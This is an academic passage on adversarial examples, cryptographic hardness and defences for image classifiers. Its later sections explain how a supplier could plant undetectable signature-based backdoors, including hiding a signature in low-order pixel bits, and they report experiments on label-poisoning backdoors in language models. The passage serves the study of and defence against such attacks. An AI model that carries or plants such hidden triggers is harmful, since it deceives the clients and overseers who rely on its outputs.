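The light that enters a camera has no digital signature. A camera could sign each file as it takes the picture, but the signature would only protect against later changes. If someone puts a sticker on a road sign, the camera signs a picture that already contains the attack.

Signatures also fail after harmless changes. Resizing a photograph or saving it again as a JPEG alters its bits, so the classifier would output $\star$. The filters in earlier sections, by contrast, relied on pictures remaining usable after moderate compression.

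Where trustworthy signatures are available, the defence hardly depends on the classifier. If $n$ is large enough, the budget $\rho n$ exceeds the number of bits in the picture, so the theorem covers even attackers who replace the whole picture. They fail because they can't sign the new picture, whatever it looks like. The classifier $h$ is still as easy to fool, and ordinary software could reject altered files before they reached it.

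The construction also creates a new key pair for each input, so that anyone can generate examples and the learner needs no extra information. An attacker with no limit on the number of changes could therefore create their own key pair and sign any picture. A real system would need a list of trusted keys.

The construction relies on harmful perturbations existing but being hard to find. No such gap is apparent for unsigned photographs, since PGD finds harmful perturbations for ordinary image classifiers in a few steps. For some artificial distributions, finding them is provably easy. Garg and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them, which showed that if the parts of an input are independent of each other, a polynomial-time attacker can find adversarial examples that change only a small share of those parts. Pixels are far from independent, so this result does not settle the matter for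 photographs. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect image classifiers.

A partial converse also holds. Suppose efficient attackers succeed noticeably less often than unbounded ones against some learner, and anyone can generate examples efficiently. Then one can generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but whose solutions no efficient algorithm can find. Each formula encodes whether the learned classifier $h$ misclassifies some input within distance $b$ of an example $x$, so solving it means finding an adversarial example. Proving such a gap without assumptions would therefore prove that P differs from NP. Any proof that a public image classifier resists efficient attackers but not unbounded ones will have to assume that some problem is hard.

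### Tasks that are hard to learn robustly

Hardness can also work against the defender. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, asked why nobody had found a robust classifier for large-scale problems. They considered four explanations:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
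4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They argued for the third explanation by constructing a task with two classes. A simple linear classifier can learn the task without robustness, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to learn it robustly. But no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can learn it robustly, even for small perturbations. Algorithms in this model receive approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. Because the result is limited to this model, it needs no unproven assumption, but it doesn't cover every algorithm.

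Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, removed this restriction by making a cryptographic assumption. In their task, one class consists of random bits and the other of output from the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which turns a short starting value, called the seed, into bits that look random. The generator works with remainders after division by $N = pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are large primes. It repeatedly takes a square root, choosing the root that is itself a square, and outputs 1 if that root is odd and 0 if it is even.

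With $p = 7$, $q = 11$ and a starting value of 4, the roots are

$$4 \to 9 \to 25 \to 16 \to 4,$$

because $9^2 = 81$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77, $25^2 = 625$ leaves 9, and so on. The output is 1, 1, 0, 0. For large primes, someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can recognise the generator's output easily. Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, nobody else can do so efficiently. This assumption holds that, without the factors of $N$, it is hard to tell which numbers are squares.

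A learner that receives only examples therefore does barely better than guessing, although a good classifier exists. To make the task more like image classification, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues add to each input one number that reveals the label but is small enough for an attacker to erase. A learner can then classify clean inputs almost perfectly, but an attacker who erases that number reduces its accuracy to near chance.

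Researchers disagree about how robust the good classifier is. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues call it maximally robust, meaning it tolerates perturbations comparable in size to the inputs themselves. They argue that the generator's outputs are so rare among all bit strings that random strings almost never lie near one. A separate argument shows that someone who knows the factors can classify unaltered inputs efficiently. But neither argument provides a classifier that is both efficient and robust to large perturbations. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) claim an efficient robust classifier for the task only when perturbations are small, and connect the case of large perturbations to open questions in number theory.

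Degwekar and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist, there are tasks for which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run, so even a defender who was given it could not use it. They also construct tasks that are hard to learn robustly even for large perturbations, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard. In that problem, the solver must find a secret string of bits from a set of clues. Each clue gives a random selection of positions and whether the secret has an odd or even number of ones there, but some of the clues are false.

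"Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results" concludes that either we can quickly learn an efficient robust classifier, or we can build new versions of useful cryptographic tools. Ten years of difficulty with CIFAR-10 do not establish the second outcome, because the right learning algorithm may not have been found yet.

Garg and colleagues strengthened their own result by attaching signatures to a task that is hard to learn robustly. Every efficient learner for the resulting task produces a classifier that an unbounded attacker can almost always fool. Yet the task also has a classifier that no efficient attacker can fool more often than it errs on clean inputs.

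These results show that the existence of a robust classifier, such as human vision, does not imply that training can find one. They do not prove that robust classifiers for photographs are hard to learn. In the artificial tasks, a cryptographic secret hides the difference between the classes, whereas people can tell cats from dogs without a secret. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are also far more accurate under attack than random guessing.

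### Undetectable backdoors

In the work described so far, the defender trains the classifier honestly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a classifier for a client and secretly adds a backdoor. The company can then slightly alter any input to make the classifier give a wrong answer.

Their first construction uses digital signatures, as Garg and colleagues' defence does, but to help the attacker. The company adds a signature check to an ordinary network. If an input contains a valid signature, the network returns a wrong label, and otherwise it behaves normally. In a CIFAR-10 picture, for example, the company could hide the signature in the lowest-order bits of the 3,072 colour values, which changes each value by at most 1/255. Only the company knows the signing key, so nobody else can create a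 picture that triggers the backdoor.

The construction works for any network and assumes only that secure signatures exist, which is equivalent to assuming that one-way functions exist. The client cannot detect the backdoor by querying the network, however many images they try in a reasonable time. But a client who can read the network's code may notice the signature check.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The company follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers the algorithm uses. This result covers only certain algorithms that learn from randomly chosen features. Quanta Magazine (2023) describes the focus on relatively simple models as one of the limitations that came with the work's mathematical rigour.

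The first construction limits what robustness tests can show. A robust network and a copy with the signature check give the same label on every input that an efficient tester can find, but the company can fool the copy on any picture with a change well below the standard budget. Therefore, no efficient test that relies only on queries can certify that a network from an untrusted supplier is robust. For example, both networks would get the same score under the Square attack.

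Certification remains possible if the client changes how they use the network. In randomized smoothing, the client adds random Gaussian noise to the picture many times and takes the most common label. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, explain what this guarantees for two classes. If the network $M$ returns a label with probability $p > 1/2$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed label stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

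$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58, enough to cover the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. With $p = 0.9$, it falls to 0.32.

This guarantee holds for any network, including one with a backdoor. It ensures that the label stays the same, but not that it is correct. A malicious company could make the network wrong on a chosen picture and everything near it, and smoothing would consistently return the wrong label. More noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but it also tends to lower $p$ and accuracy.

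### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger guarantee for tasks with a simple mathematical structure. The client queries the untrusted model on random inputs rather than the actual input, and calculates the answer from the outputs.

Alam and Saalmann explain the idea with polynomials in modular arithmetic. Suppose the correct answer is $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 5x_2$, reduced modulo 101, and the client wants $f(2, 4)$. The client picks a random direction, say (10, 7), and asks about two points on the line through (2, 4):

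$$f(12, 11) = 91, \qquad f(22, 18) = 55.$$

Along this line the answers change by equal steps, so the answer at (2, 4) is $2 \cdot 91 - 55 = 127$, which is 26 modulo 101. This is correct, since $3 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 4 = 26$. A backdoor at (2, 4) does no harm because the client never asks about that point. Each question on its own looks completely random, so the company cannot prepare wrong answers without making the model wrong in general. For a polynomial of degree $d$, the client needs $d + 1$ questions. If the model errs on at most one in $3(d+1)$ inputs, all the replies are correct with probability at least 2/3. The client can repeat the procedure and take the most common result.

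Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended this to functions of real numbers that are close to linear or polynomial. Nobody has found a comparable structure in photographs, so there is no known way to use a network's answers about random pictures to calculate whether a particular picture shows a cat. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question what structure such a defence requires.

A client could also demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training program with random numbers from an honest source. Such a proof would prevent tampering with the randomness or the weights, but not with the training data. Alam and Saalmann say that these proofs still need practical work before they are efficient enough for large models.

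### Backdoors planted through labels

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who influences training only by choosing labels. The attacker picks a secret rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor, and labels the training examples accordingly. Kaneko proves that such a rule cannot be both easy to plant and hard to recover.

If training on labelled examples produces a model that follows the secret rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, ordinary training cannot learn it either, so the attacker's backdoor will not work.

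This needs no cryptographic assumption, but the defender must have labelled examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges that getting these examples may be the harder part. The result doesn't contradict Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, whose attacker controls the weights or the random numbers.

Kaneko tested the claim on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. Kaneko did not test image classifiers, but the proof does not depend on the type of model, so someone who can only mislabel training images cannot plant a signature-based backdoor. The proof does not extend to keyed image defences, because their key changes the training images themselves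 and not just the labels.

### Detecting an attack and correcting it

Some defences, such as Kaul and colleagues' prime-rounding detector, try to recognise attacked images, while filters try to restore the correct label. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare these two aims in a three-round game. The defender trains a model $f$ and sends it to the attacker, but may keep some other information from training secret. The attacker then returns a batch of inputs, and the defender responds.

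Defence by detection must raise an alarm whenever $f$ makes too many errors on the batch. Defence by mitigation may instead return better answers than $f$ does. Neither defence may often raise an alarm on ordinary inputs. The attacker can submit any inputs, with no perturbation budget, but must run in polynomial time.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove, without any cryptographic assumption, that a classification task has a detecting defence exactly when it has a mitigating one. A detector gives a mitigating defence because a mitigating defence may also raise an alarm instead of answering. To turn a mitigating defence into a detector, the defender compares its corrected labels with those of $f$ and raises an alarm if too many differ.

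Suppose the permitted error rate is 1 per cent, a batch contains 100 pictures, and the defender raises an alarm if more than four labels change. If $f$ gets more than seven labels wrong, the defender will almost always raise an alarm, because the corrected labels can contain only a few errors. The conversion loses a little accuracy but needs hardly any extra computation. Florian Tramèr's earlier result, for perturbations of limited size, required an inefficient conversion.

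For image filters, this means that a filter that reliably restored the right labels against informed attackers would also provide a good detector. The defender could classify each picture with and without the filter and compare the labels. So if no efficient detector exists for some classification task, no efficient filter can reliably restore the labels either. The theorem doesn't establish whether either defence exists for photographs, and it assumes that the defender trained the model honestly.

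The equivalence fails for generative tasks, in which many answers are correct and a changed answer is no longer evidence of an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which the defender can correct attacks but provably cannot detect them. The result assumes secure signatures, a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, and short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement. The attacker encrypts a question slightly too hard for the model, so it looks like any other encrypted question. The defender can still answer it after collecting a few more training examples.

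In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Gluch and colleagues prove that every learning task has at least one of three things: a defence against adversarial inputs, a watermark that lets a model's owner recognise its outputs, or a transferable attack. A transferable attack here is an efficient method for generating inputs that look like ordinary data and fool every efficient defender. If image classification had such an attack, a secret key would not help, since a defender with a key is still an efficient defender. They construct a task with a transferable attack, but they build it from encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. They also prove that defences exist for tasks of bounded VC dimension, a standard measure of how complicated the possible classification rules are.
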